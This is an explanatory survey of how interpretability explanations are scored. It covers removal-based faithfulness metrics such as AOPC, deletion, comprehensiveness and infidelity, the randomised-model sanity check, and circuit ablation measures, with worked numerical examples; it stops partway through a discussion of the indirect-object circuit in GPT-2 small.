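# How Interpretability Is Measured, and Why the Measures Disagree

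## What is scored, and the main kinds of score

Interpretability is the study of how machine-learning models arrive at their outputs and how to explain this in terms a person can follow. A large neural network computes with millions or billions of learned numbers, and nobody can read the reasons for a prediction directly from them. Researchers therefore produce explanations, such as a heatmap over a photograph, a written description of one internal unit, or a short list of rules. A wrong explanation can look much like a right one, so researchers also need ways to score explanations. They have produced several hundred scores, and many with similar names measure different things.

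### Four kinds of explanation

An attribution is a list of numbers giving how much each input feature mattered to one output. An input feature is a part of what the model receives, such as a pixel, a word or a table column. For images, researchers usually draw the attribution as a heatmap, or saliency map. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) shows heatmaps for the image classifier Inception v3 on a photograph of a junco, a small bird. The simplest attribution method is the gradient, which measures how much a slight change to each pixel would change the model's score for a class. For a model that computes f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient is the pair (w₁, w₂).

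Other explanations describe a single unit inside the model. The unit may be one of the network's own neurons, but a neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, which makes it hard to describe briefly. A common remedy is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that takes the list of numbers produced by one layer of the model and rebuilds it as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary. Each unit of the dictionary is called a latent. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) mostly uses dictionaries with 64 times as many latents as the list has numbers, and with 32 latents active at once. A layer of 1,000 numbers therefore gets 64,000 latents, 32 of which are used to rebuild the list at each token (a word or word fragment). Heap and colleagues observed that a significant proportion of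 latents are active on only one token or a handful. The explanation of such a latent is its label, for example "active on this word".

A circuit is a subset of a model's internal parts and connections that a researcher claims produces a given behaviour. For example, a language model might complete "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". A circuit for this behaviour would include the parts that detect the repeated name, the parts that suppress it and the parts that copy the other name to the output.

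Some models are small enough to serve as their own explanation. *Interpretability and Explainability* (Marcinkevičs and Vogt, 2020) describes a falling rule list that Wang and Rudin built to predict whether a mass in a mammogram is malignant. Its if-then rules are ordered from highest to lowest estimated risk. A doctor reads from the top and stops at the first rule that fits the patient.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

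Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, insisted on separating two qualities that earlier papers had often treated as one. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does, while plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to a person.

An explanation can sound sensible without being accurate, and vice versa. Suppose a team trains a second network, on reasons written by people, to explain a classifier's decisions. Its explanations will sound sensible, but nothing ensures that they reflect the classifier's computation. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes et al., 2022) describes the opposite case, in which a model trained on flawed data learns nonsensical relations and an accurate explanation shows them. A reader may then blame the explanation for a fault in the model.

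Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst kind. Their example is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes the accompanying explanation for the model's real grounds. They conclude that tests of faithfulness should not use people's opinions of an explanation or labels that people supply, since anyone who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. The argument is strong for ordinary models, but weaker where researchers built the mechanism themselves and know the right answer.

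They also argue against treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. An explanation is an approximation and loses information, so a critic can always find some input on which it departs from the model. They would rather measure how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or region of inputs. Researchers still have no agreed way to do this. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes validating faithfulness as an open problem, because nobody can observe the decision process directly and the available proxies rest on different assumptions.

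### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, sorted evaluations by who takes part and what they do.

- **Application-grounded evaluation** puts experts on the real task. Doctors diagnose patients with the help of the explanation, and the researcher checks whether they do better. An important baseline is how much explanations written by people help with the same task.
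- **Human-grounded evaluation** puts lay people on a simplified task. They might pick the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from the input and the explanation, or say what would have to change for the output to differ. In one such experiment, by Ribeiro and colleagues, workers on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk used explanations to choose the best of several text classifiers.
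- **Functionally-grounded evaluation** uses a formula and no people. The formula might count the rules in a list, or measure how far a classifier's accuracy on handwritten digits falls after the researcher masks the pixels an attribution ranked highest.

Expert studies cost the most and formulas the least. Doshi-Velez and Kim say a formula is most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the kind of explanation it scores highly. For example, a researcher who shows that one rule list is shorter than another has shown an improvement only if shorter lists help readers.

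A study with expert users can show that an explanation is useful without testing whether it is faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with an imaginary system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, although no highlight has anything to do with the model's reasoning. Nauta and colleagues collect further complaints about user studies, including that results rarely replicate and that participants favour simple explanations close to their own expectations. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026) nonetheless calls studies with people the gold standard for whether explanations help people, and there are few good alternatives for answering that narrower question.

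### What researchers do in practice

Nauta and colleagues reviewed 312 papers that introduced an explanation method at twelve large computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020. Of these papers, 33% offered only anecdotal evidence, meaning a few examples that looked reasonable, while 58% included some quantitative evaluation and 22% reported a user study. Domain experts took part in 23% of those studies, so about one paper in twenty reached the application-grounded level. Papers relied less on anecdotes over the period, but the share with user studies stayed near 20%.

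The same review broke the quality of an explanation into twelve properties. Those about content are:

- correctness, their word for faithfulness;
- completeness, how much of the model's behaviour the explanation covers;
- consistency, the same explanation for identical inputs;
- continuity, similar explanations for similar inputs;
- contrastivity, whether it helps to answer "why not?" or "what if?" questions;
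- covariate complexity, how hard its terms and their interactions are to understand.

Three properties concern how an explanation is presented. Compactness is its size, composition is its format and organisation, and confidence is whether it includes accurate information about certainty. Three more concern the user. Context is the explanation's relevance to the user's needs, coherence is its agreement with prior knowledge and hence its plausibility, and controllability is whether the user can correct or interact with it.

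Most papers with a quantitative evaluation covered one or two of the twelve. Seventy-three covered exactly one, often coherence. Much of the apparent rigour in this literature therefore came from putting a number on whether the explanation looks right.

*What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) divides the list differently. It compares the mathematical definitions behind the names and finds that almost all fall under robustness, fidelity, compactness and homogeneity. It also finds that papers use one term for different quantities and different terms for the same quantity. Its own "homogeneity" means equal quality across subgroups of inputs, whereas in work on clustering the word means that each group contains a single labelled class.

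The VXAI survey by Dembinsky and colleagues is the largest count so far, though it covers only measures that need no human participants. The team reviewed 1,459 papers, kept 362 that proposed a measure or a variant of one, and merged more than 400 measures into 41 groups. They sorted the groups under seven aims: parsimony, plausibility, coverage, fidelity, continuity, consistency and efficiency. Fidelity, which is roughly faithfulness, is a direct aim of 18 groups, and plausibility of 12. Few of the measures have a threshold for a good score. For attributions, 25 groups are applicable, while the literature directly supports only two for explanations in natural language. Neither review lists circuits by name among its explanation types, and the scores for circuits come from a largely separate literature on the internals of neural networks.

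### Reliability and validity

With so many measures available, researchers need a way to judge them. Psychology and education have long used two criteria, reliability and validity. A measure is reliable if it gives the same result when repeated with changes that should not matter. It is valid if it tracks the property it is named after. For example, the word count of an explanation is perfectly reliable, but it would not be a valid measure of faithfulness.

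A score's reliability depends on which condition varies. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) examined automated interpretability scores, in which a language model uses a description of an internal unit to predict when the unit is active. Under one version of the score, rankings of units stayed largely consistent when the descriptions were paraphrased, but were less consistent than chance with a fresh random draw.

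Validity is harder to establish because the property can't be observed directly. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) lists the usual kinds of evidence. A measure should cover the whole property, not just the part that is easy to count. It should correlate with an outside criterion and with measures of related properties, but not with measures of unrelated ones. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) adds other kinds of evidence, including the consequences of using the measure. If two faithfulness scores rank the same explanations in opposite orders, they fail the correlation test, and at least one must be measuring something else or a different part of faithfulness.

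### The untrained-model control

The best-known validity check in this field was first developed for heatmaps. Visual appeal had often guided the design of heatmap methods, and Adebayo and colleagues suspected that judging heatmaps by eye was unreliable. In 2018 they took trained image classifiers and replaced the weights with random values, layer by layer from the output end, recomputing the heatmap at each step. By the last step the network had lost everything it had learned, so a heatmap that depends on what the network learned should change substantially along the way.

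The attributions from plain gradients and from GradCAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer, changed. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, showed no change, either alone or combined with GradCAM. With integrated gradients and gradient times input, the outline of the junco stayed visible after many layers of randomisation, but the signs of the attributions were scrambled almost at once, and the correlation between the old and new signed rankings fell to zero.

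The team also trained networks on shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise. Guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as relevant. An edge detector, which uses neither a model nor training data, produced pictures very similar to some of the heatmaps. Viewers had apparently been crediting the methods for tracing the object's outlines.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later found that the test's results depend on the task, and that guided backpropagation passes when the task contains several objects and only one determines the label. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) argued that a method can fail for reasons other than ignoring the model's weights. Nauta and colleagues had treated passing the test as necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation, but given these two papers, a failure also needs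 further checking before anyone discards the method.

Heap and colleagues applied the same idea to the scores. They trained sparse autoencoders on language models from the Pythia family and on copies with randomised weights, had a language model describe the latents, and scored the descriptions. In many settings the trained and randomised models scored similarly, with a narrower gap in larger models. The scores do measure something real, since they fell to near chance, but only when the researchers fed the model fresh noise in place of each word. Latents from the randomised models tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every depth, while latents in the later layers of trained models were less tied to particular tokens. A description such as "active on this word" can be accurate even for a latent in an untrained network. The score measures how well a description fits its latent, so a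 high average is weak evidence that the autoencoder has found anything the model learned.

Some measures do score a trained model higher than an untrained one. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, compared a trained and an untrained Pythia-1B. The trained model scored clearly better on most measures that use labelled data and slightly better on automated interpretability, but the untrained model scored better on one measure, targeted probe perturbation. Some of these comparisons are unreliable, because simple classifiers fitted to the untrained model's activity start from a lower accuracy (84%, against 94% for the trained model).

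### The kinds of measure

Measures also differ in what a researcher needs to run them. In the VXAI survey, 26 of the 41 groups need at most the explanation, the input and a record of the model's outputs or internal activity. Seven require altered inputs, six require an altered model, and two require a specially prepared setting where the right answer is known. The table adds measures that involve people and measures designed for latents and circuits.

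| Kind of measure | Question | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Removing input features | Does the output change when the features ranked highest are gone? | Ability to run the model on altered inputs |
| Intervening on internal parts | Does the behaviour depend on the parts in the explanation? | Access to the model's internals |
| Counting size or sparsity | How much does a reader have to take in? | The explanation; for latents, a record of activity |
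| Judgement by people | Does the explanation convince or help someone? | Participants; experts for the real task |
| Judgement by a language model | Does a description predict when a latent or neuron is active? | A record of activity and a second model |
| Agreement with labels | Does a unit, group or heatmap match a category or region that people marked? | Labelled data; often a record of activity |
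| Models with known workings | Does the explanation recover the actual mechanism? | A model or dataset built for the purpose |
| Untrained-model control | Does the score drop when the model has learned nothing? | A randomised copy of the model or dictionary |

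## Tests that remove parts of the input

If an attribution ranks the input features correctly, removing the top ones should lower the output more than removing the same number at random. Many faithfulness scores for attributions are based on this idea. The comparison with random removal is needed because almost any classifier loses confidence as more of its input is removed, whichever parts are removed first.

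### Region perturbation

In an early version of the test, Bach and colleagues took black-and-white images of handwritten digits, flipped the pixels that a heatmap ranked highest, and tracked the classifier's score. According to *Analyzing Classifiers* (2015), this "pixel flipping" showed that the heatmaps had found the image properties that determined the decision.

A pixel in a colour photograph has no opposite value to flip to. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, therefore extended the test to regions of colour images. It runs as follows:

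1. Compute a heatmap for an image x and the class score f(x).
2. Use the heatmap to order the regions of the image from most to least relevant: r₁, r₂, and so on up to r_L.
3. Start from x⁽⁰⁾ = x. At step k, replace the pixel values in region r_k and leave all earlier replacements in place. This gives x⁽ᵏ⁾.
4. Run the classifier on each altered image and record f(x⁽ᵏ⁾).
5. Average the drops in the score over all steps and all images.

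The result is the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC):

AOPC = 1/(L+1) · mean over images of Σₖ [f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)], with k running from 0 to L

A higher AOPC is better. Suppose a score starts at 0.9 and falls to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 as three regions are removed. The drops are 0, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7, and their average is 0.425. If another heatmap ranks the same three regions in a different order and the score falls to 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2, the average is 0.275. Both runs end at 0.2 because they remove the same regions, so the averages differ only because of the order. The size of the attributions doesn't affect AOPC if the order stays the same, so a heatmap that gives three regions the values 100, 2 and 1 gets the same result as one that gives them 3, 2 and 1.

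Researchers often also run the test in reverse, removing the least relevant regions first. The score should then stay high for longer, and the area between the two curves is another measure.

Samek and colleagues compared three kinds of heatmap on three large photograph collections. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the class score back through the network so that the pixels' relevances add up to that score, beat both plain gradients and an older method called deconvolution. The researchers argue that a gradient shows which changes would make a picture more or less like a car, whereas a user wants to know what in the picture is evidence for a car. The result fits their argument, but Bach, whose group had introduced LRP, also helped design the test.

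### Deletion and insertion

Deletion removes the most relevant patches first and reports the area under the confidence curve, so lower is better. Insertion starts from an empty image and restores the most relevant patches first. A good ranking should bring confidence back quickly, so a higher area is better. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, credit Petsiuk and colleagues with popularising the pair. They recorded confidence after every 5% of patches and reported the area for the whole curve and for the first 30% of steps, which focuses on the patches that stand out most in the heatmap.

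The procedure also works on tables, with columns in place of patches. In *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) replaced columns one at a time in order of importance. Their software had only an image version of the test, so they reshaped each row to treat its columns as pixels. They call the score selectivity. AOPC, deletion and selectivity come from nearly the same experiment, but a good explanation scores high on AOPC and low on deletion and selectivity, so anyone comparing published results has to check first whether higher or lower is better.

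### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Some explanations pick out a set of features and do not rank them. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2020) gave two scores for such sets in *ERASER*, a benchmark for text classifiers that highlight the words behind a decision. Let S be the chosen set:

comprehensiveness(S) = f(x) − f(x without S)

sufficiency(S) = f(x) − f(S alone)

Comprehensiveness is the drop after removing the set, and higher is better. Sufficiency is the drop when the model receives only the set, and lower is better, so a set that suffices confusingly has a low sufficiency score.

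The two can reverse each other on a very small model. Take

f(x) = max(x₁, x₂) + 0.3·x₃

at the input (1, 1, 1), where the output is 1.3, and let removal set a value to 0.

| Set | Output without the set | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Output from the set alone | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {x₁} | 1.3 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| {x₃} | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.0 |

Comprehensiveness ranks {x₃} above {x₁}, and sufficiency ranks them the other way around. Both scores are correct about the model, and they disagree because x₁ and x₂ are redundant. Removing x₁ does not change the output, because x₂ still supplies the maximum, yet x₁ alone produces most of the output. Nothing replaces x₃, so removing it always lowers the output by 0.3, although it contributes little by itself.

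This kind of redundancy is common. For example, a film review may contain both "dreadful" and "a waste of time", and either one may be enough for a classifier to label the review negative.

The conflict remains with larger sets. Among pairs, {x₁, x₂} scores best on comprehensiveness, with a drop of 1.0 against 0.3 for {x₁, x₃}, but {x₁, x₃} scores best on sufficiency, with no shortfall. Deletion and insertion scores for full rankings conflict in the same way. In the next table, each area is the mean of the four outputs along the curve, and exchanging x₁ and x₂ would not change the results.

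| Ranking | Outputs during deletion | Area (lower is better) | Outputs during insertion | Area (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁, x₂, x₃ | 1.3, 1.3, 0.3, 0 | 0.725 | 0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.3 | 0.825 |
| x₁, x₃, x₂ | 1.3, 1.3, 1.0, 0 | 0.900 | 0, 1.0, 1.3, 1.3 | 0.900 |
| x₃, x₁, x₂ | 1.3, 1.0, 1.0, 0 | 0.825 | 0, 0.3, 1.3, 1.3 | 0.725 |

The ranking x₁, x₃, x₂ is the best of the three for insertion and the worst for deletion. Averaging the two areas would hide this difference.

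The set of all three features does well on both scores. Removing it produces the full drop of 1.3 and keeping it leaves no shortfall, but it explains nothing. Poppi, Cornia and colleagues (2021) exploited a similar loophole with Fake-CAM, a deliberately uninformative heatmap that marks every pixel of an image as fully relevant except one in the corner. A common score at the time measured how far the classifier's confidence fell when the image was multiplied by the heatmap. Fake-CAM leaves nearly the whole image intact, so confidence hardly falls and the score is excellent. Comparisons of comprehensiveness or sufficiency therefore make sense only between sets of the same size. For rankings, DeYoung and colleagues averaged the scores over several fixed fractions of the text.

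### Infidelity and its relatives

The measures so far use only the order of the features or their membership of a set. Infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues introduced in 2019, also uses the sizes of the attributions. Let Φ be the attribution and I a random change that the researcher subtracts from the input:

infidelity(Φ) = average over I of [I·Φ − (f(x) − f(x − I))]²

I·Φ is the sum of each feature's change times its attribution. This is the drop in output that the attribution predicts, and f(x) − f(x − I) is the actual drop. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the two, so zero is a perfect score.

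In the max example, no attribution reaches zero infidelity if the test can remove any combination of features. Removing x₁ alone or x₂ alone changes nothing, so each would need an attribution of 0. But removing both lowers the output by 1.0, so their attributions would have to add up to 1. The even split (0.5, 0.5, 0.3) is right for the joint removal and wrong by 0.5 for each single removal. The remaining error comes from the interaction between x₁ and x₂, which three separate numbers cannot represent. A poor infidelity score can therefore mean either that the attribution is bad or that no attribution fits the model well.

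Several other scores follow from a different choice of I or a different way of comparing the predicted and actual drops. Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026), in *DocXEval*, define the following:

- **Sensitivity-N** removes random subsets of N features and averages the squared errors.
- **Faithfulness correlation** removes random subsets too, but reports the correlation between the summed attributions and the drops.
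- **Faithfulness estimate** removes one feature at a time and reports the same kind of correlation.
- **Monotonicity** adds features back from least to most important and gives 1 if the output rises all the way, otherwise 0.

Correlation does not depend on scale. If a method doubles all its attributions, its faithfulness correlation stays the same while its infidelity usually changes.

### What goes in the gap

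Few models accept an input with a piece missing, so a researcher who removes a feature has to replace it with something. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes three options: a fixed reference value, such as zero or the average; values drawn from the dataset regardless of the other features; or values drawn from cases that match the features still present. The second and third options agree only when the features are independent of one another.

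In a table of ages and heights, replacing a three-year-old's height with the population average produces a toddler 165 cm tall, and drawing a height at random will usually do something similar. The training data probably contained no such row, so if the model's output changes a great deal, it may be because height mattered or because the model behaves unpredictably on inputs unlike its training data. Drawing heights only from other three-year-olds avoids the impossible row, but it removes less information because age still provides most of the information that height did. The distribution of one feature given the others is also hard to estimate when there are many features.

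In images, these tests can also miss the importance of empty space. Samek and colleagues give the example of a handwritten 3. A heatmap for it should mark the horizontal bar in the middle and also the empty space on the left, where an 8 would have a stroke. If the test removes pixels by painting them in the background colour, removing the empty space changes nothing, so a heatmap gets no credit for correctly marking it.

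Saifullah and colleagues chose their replacement values by experiment. They removed 10%, 25%, 40% and 80% of the features at random from scanned documents, tried several replacements for the text, the positions and the image, and kept those that reduced the model's accuracy least. They reasoned that every replacement removes information, so any extra loss of accuracy more likely comes from the strangeness of the altered input. This is a sensible first filter, but it can also select replacements that preserve accuracy only because they fail to hide the information.

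### Retraining and imputation

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2019) proposed a remedy that takes more computation, called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). The researcher removes the highest-ranked pixels from every training and test image, fills the gaps with a fixed value, and trains a new network on the altered images. The better the attribution, the more accuracy the new network should lose compared with one trained after random removal. Because the new network is trained on images with filled gaps, the gaps are no longer unfamiliar input. Poolpol and colleagues recount that several attribution methods did little better than random rankings on this test.

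Retraining changes what the test measures, because the new network is not the one the attribution explained. Suppose a dataset contains two identical columns, x₁ and x₂, and the original model used only x₁. A faithful attribution ranks x₁ first. After ROAR removes x₁, the new network learns to use x₂ and loses no accuracy, so the faithful attribution scores badly. ROAR is therefore a better measure of which features carry information found nowhere else in the data than of which features the original model used. It also requires new training runs for every attribution method and every fraction removed.

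The shape of the gaps can also reveal the class. A heatmap for a bird tends to mark bird-shaped areas, so a network can learn to recognise the class from the outline of what is missing. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) made this criticism in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* and proposed ROAD, for "remove and debias". ROAD fills each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, which makes the gaps harder to see and avoids retraining the network. However, a large filled area is still an unnatural blur, and filling from neighbours can restore some of the information that was meant to be removed. The method also doesn't work on tabular data, because columns don't have neighbours as pixels do. Neither ROAR nor ROAD resolves the conflict in the max example, since that model has a well-defined output for every combination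 of zeros and ones.

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches that exchange information through a mechanism called attention, so a researcher can also remove a patch by blocking it from that exchange. Poolpol and colleagues consider this method, attention masking, the most principled form of removal because it needs no replacement value. But a network trained only on complete images may still respond oddly to a partial one.

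### How far the scores agree

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues found in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2020) that researchers computed nominally identical scores in different ways, and that these differences significantly affected the results. They also applied reliability measures from psychological testing to the scores of individual heatmaps, and concluded that the scores could be too unreliable and inconsistent for ranking heatmap methods.

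Saifullah and colleagues have since run a much larger comparison of average scores. They scored 13 attribution methods with 17 measures on eight collections of scanned documents, using four language and document models, and computed rank correlations between the measures. AOPC, sufficiency, faithfulness estimate, faithfulness correlation and the area between the two removal curves agreed strongly. Sensitivity-N correlated moderately with them, at around 0.5 to 0.65. Infidelity and monotonicity did not correlate with the rest. Monotonicity was 0 most of the time, because even a small dip in the curve fails the test. Infidelity was nearly identical for all methods except the two that rely on attention.

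This result is more encouraging than the 2020 paper's, but the two are compatible. Scores can be erratic on single heatmaps and still rank methods similarly when averaged over hundreds of documents. For the same reason, AOPC and sufficiency can agree here even though redundancy can make them disagree on a single input. Some of the agreement also comes from the study's design, because the team derived the area between the curves from the AOPC calculation, and the strongly correlated measures all used the same replacement values and feature grouping.

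The shared replacement values also favour certain attribution methods. Feature ablation, one of the 13, replaces each feature with the reference value and records the change in the output. Faithfulness estimate makes the same replacements and measures how well the attributions correlate with the changes, so feature ablation is almost certain to do well. Feature ablation and occlusion, which slides a replacement window over the input, considerably outperformed the other methods on that measure. Occlusion also ranked as the most faithful method overall. This ranking is good evidence that occlusion predicts the effect of this type of removal, but weaker evidence that it describes how the model processes an ordinary document.

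Occlusion, integrated gradients and raw attention stood out most consistently across all the criteria, but they gave different answers about whether one model, LayoutLMv3, relied mainly on the text or on the look of the page. Saifullah and colleagues took the top 10% of features from each method's explanations of the model on a document classification task. Image patches made up 18% of these features for integrated gradients, 59% for occlusion and 83% for raw attention.

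### Testing the scores on damaged explanations

Two scores can correlate and still both be wrong. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, built pairs of explanations in which they knew which one was better. They used 13 tabular datasets, four model families and four explanation methods, and expressed each explanation as a set of curves, each showing one feature's effect at each of its values. They then damaged the curves, either by adding noise in proportion to the curve's variation or by shuffling the effects among the feature's values. Shuffling the curve for age, for example, keeps the same effects but attaches them to the wrong ages.

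The table gives the share of cases in which each established measure ranked the intact explanation above the damaged one. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Measure | Mild noise (0.5×) | Strong noise (2×) | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 0.940 | 0.994 | 0.998 |
| Max-sensitivity | 0.957 | 0.961 | 0.956 |
| Infidelity | 0.757 | 0.962 | 0.347 |
| Sparseness | 0.368 | 0.364 | 0.291 |
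| Complexity | 0.341 | 0.338 | 0.283 |

Faithfulness correlation and infidelity both compare predicted with actual changes, but they disagree completely on shuffled explanations. Infidelity usually gives the shuffled version the better score. Selbæk and Hammer argue that this happens because shuffling preserves the sizes of the effects and infidelity, as they computed it, largely tests size. Max-sensitivity measures how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly, so it does well here without testing faithfulness directly. Sparseness and complexity measure only how concentrated an attribution is, and noise tends to concentrate it.

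Selbæk and Hammer proposed their own measure, which adds up the curves to rebuild the model's predictions and checks the fit on new data. It ranked the pairs correctly 96.7% of the time on average, against 98.0% for faithfulness correlation, a difference that was not statistically significant. They acknowledge that testing with damaged curves may favor a measure based on curves.

The poor results for infidelity are evidence against one common setting, which adds Gaussian noise to the input, and weaker evidence about the general formula. Both the document study and Selbæk and Hammer used this setting. Sensitivity-N, which is infidelity with the noise replaced by removal of whole features, did correlate with the other scores in the document study.

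### Changing the protocol

Even a single score can give different results when only the details of removal change. Poolpol and colleagues tested this on breast MRI scans. They trained a transformer to sort 3D scans into no lesion, benign and malignant, and explained its predictions on 116 test scans with seven heatmap methods. They then ran the deletion test with four kinds of removal: black patches, white patches, patches at the lowest intensity in the scan, and attention masking. These are the deletion areas for four of the methods and for random removal, where lower is better:

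| Order of removal | Black | Lowest intensity | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

The top two methods under black patches swap ranks in the next two columns and tie under attention masking. Poolpol and colleagues present this as evidence that rankings depend on the type of removal, but the two methods' confidence intervals overlap in every column, so the swap could easily be chance.

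The black-patch results in the first column are more worrying, because no method is clearly better than random removal and HiResCAM is slightly worse. The black value lay far outside the range of intensities in the test scans. A uniform guess among three classes gives each a probability of about 0.33, so areas near 0.35 suggest that the first few black patches ruined the prediction wherever they fell. The same heatmaps beat random removal by a wide margin under attention masking, but a researcher who had tried only black patches might have concluded that none of them was any good. Poolpol and colleagues blame fixed-intensity patches in general, though white patches separate the best methods from random removal quite well in their results.

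Other choices also changed which method scored better. Grad-CAM had the better insertion area (0.637 against 0.621), while gradient attention rollout did better over the first 30% of deletion (0.110 against 0.117). These gaps are again small for a test of 116 scans on a single model, which classified only 57% of them correctly.

Whether a heatmap refers to a particular class had a larger effect. Grad-CAM explains the score for one class, such as malignant, whereas plain attention maps show where the network looks regardless of class. When Poolpol and colleagues averaged Grad-CAM's heatmaps over the three classes, its deletion area worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, close to the 0.512 for random removal. Plain attention from the last layer scored 0.407. Whether Grad-CAM beats attention therefore depends on whether it can use the class, and a benchmark that mixes both kinds of heatmap partly measures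 that difference.

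## Tests that intervene inside the model

To test a claim about which parts of a language model produce a behaviour, researchers run the model on an ordinary input and change the output of those parts partway through. If the model then fails at the task, the behaviour depended on those parts, at least under that kind of change. Changing the input instead, for example by removing the word "John" from a sentence, can show that the model's answer depended on that word, but not which parts of the model used it.

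Most of this work concerns transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Each layer of a transformer contains attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and an MLP, a block of neurons that processes each token position separately. Every head and MLP adds its output to a running total, which later heads and MLPs take as input. A logit is the model's raw score for a possible next token. Researchers usually measure the effect of an intervention with the logit difference, which is the right answer's logit minus that of a chosen wrong answer.

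### Zero, mean and resampling ablation

A researcher who switches off an internal part has to put some value in its place, just as with a removed pixel. There are three common choices:

- **Zero ablation** sets the part's output to zero.
- **Mean ablation** sets it to the part's average output over a set of reference inputs.
- **Resampling ablation**, also known as activation patching, uses the output that the same part gave on a different input.

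Suppose a part of the model outputs 5.2 when the subject of a sentence is singular and 4.8 when it is plural. Later parts may work properly only when they receive something near 5. Mean ablation replaces the output with its average, 5.0, which removes only the difference between singular and plural. Zero ablation replaces it with 0, which also removes the constant 5, so the model may fail for a reason unrelated to grammar. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found in *Interpretability in the Wild* that zero ablation gave noisy results, and they suspected this was why.

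The other two choices also have problems. An average can be a value that the part never produces. For example, if a part outputs either −1 or 1, its mean may be 0. A resampled value is a real output, but it comes from another sentence and may contradict what the rest of the model has computed about this one. All three kinds of ablation therefore give the remaining parts inputs they would rarely or never receive normally.

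The results of mean and resampling ablation also depend on the choice of reference inputs, because both methods preserve whatever those inputs have in common. If every reference sentence ends where a name should follow, the ablated parts can still signal that a name comes next, but not which name.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Suppose a researcher claims that a circuit C produces some behaviour of a model M. Let m be the average logit difference on the task. The researcher measures it four times: for the full model, m(M); with every part ablated, m(∅); with everything outside the circuit ablated, m(C); and with only the circuit ablated, m(M∖C). Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, use these definitions:

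circuit faithfulness = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

circuit completeness = [m(M∖C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. For example, suppose the full model scores 4.0, the fully ablated model 0.5, the circuit alone 3.3, and the model without the circuit 1.2. Faithfulness is then (3.3 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 2.8 / 3.5 = 0.8, and completeness is (1.2 − 0.5) / 3.5 = 0.2. Some papers do not subtract the fully ablated score and would report a faithfulness of 3.3 / 4.0, or 82.5%, for the same circuit.

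Redundancy can make the two scores disagree, as it did with comprehensiveness and sufficiency. If a model contains two identical copies of a circuit and either is enough for the task, one copy alone has a faithfulness of 1 but also a completeness of 1, which is as bad as an empty circuit's. Faithfulness can also exceed 1 when the circuit leaves out parts of the model that normally work against the right answer.

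The whole model always gets a perfect score on both measures, so researchers add a third requirement, minimality: the circuit should contain no unnecessary parts. Removing parts one at a time is a poor test, because each copy of a duplicated mechanism would look unnecessary while the other was present. Wang and colleagues therefore look, for each part v, for a set K of other parts in the circuit such that removing v makes a large difference once K has gone:

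minimality score of v = |m(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − m(C∖K)|

In the example with two copies, K would be the whole second copy. Removing any essential part of the first copy then stops the behaviour.

### The indirect-object circuit

Wang and colleagues developed these criteria while studying how GPT-2 small, a language model with 144 attention heads, completes sentences like the earlier one in which John gives a drink to Mary. They claimed that 26 heads are mainly responsible for this behavior and called the heads that copy the right name to the output "name movers".

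The team found the heads by working backwards from the output. They replaced one head's output with its output on a sentence containing three unrelated names, and let the change reach only the parts they were studying. To test the finished circuit, they replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's mean output over such sentences. The logit difference was 3.56 for the full model and 0.46 lower for the circuit, so the circuit kept 87% of it.

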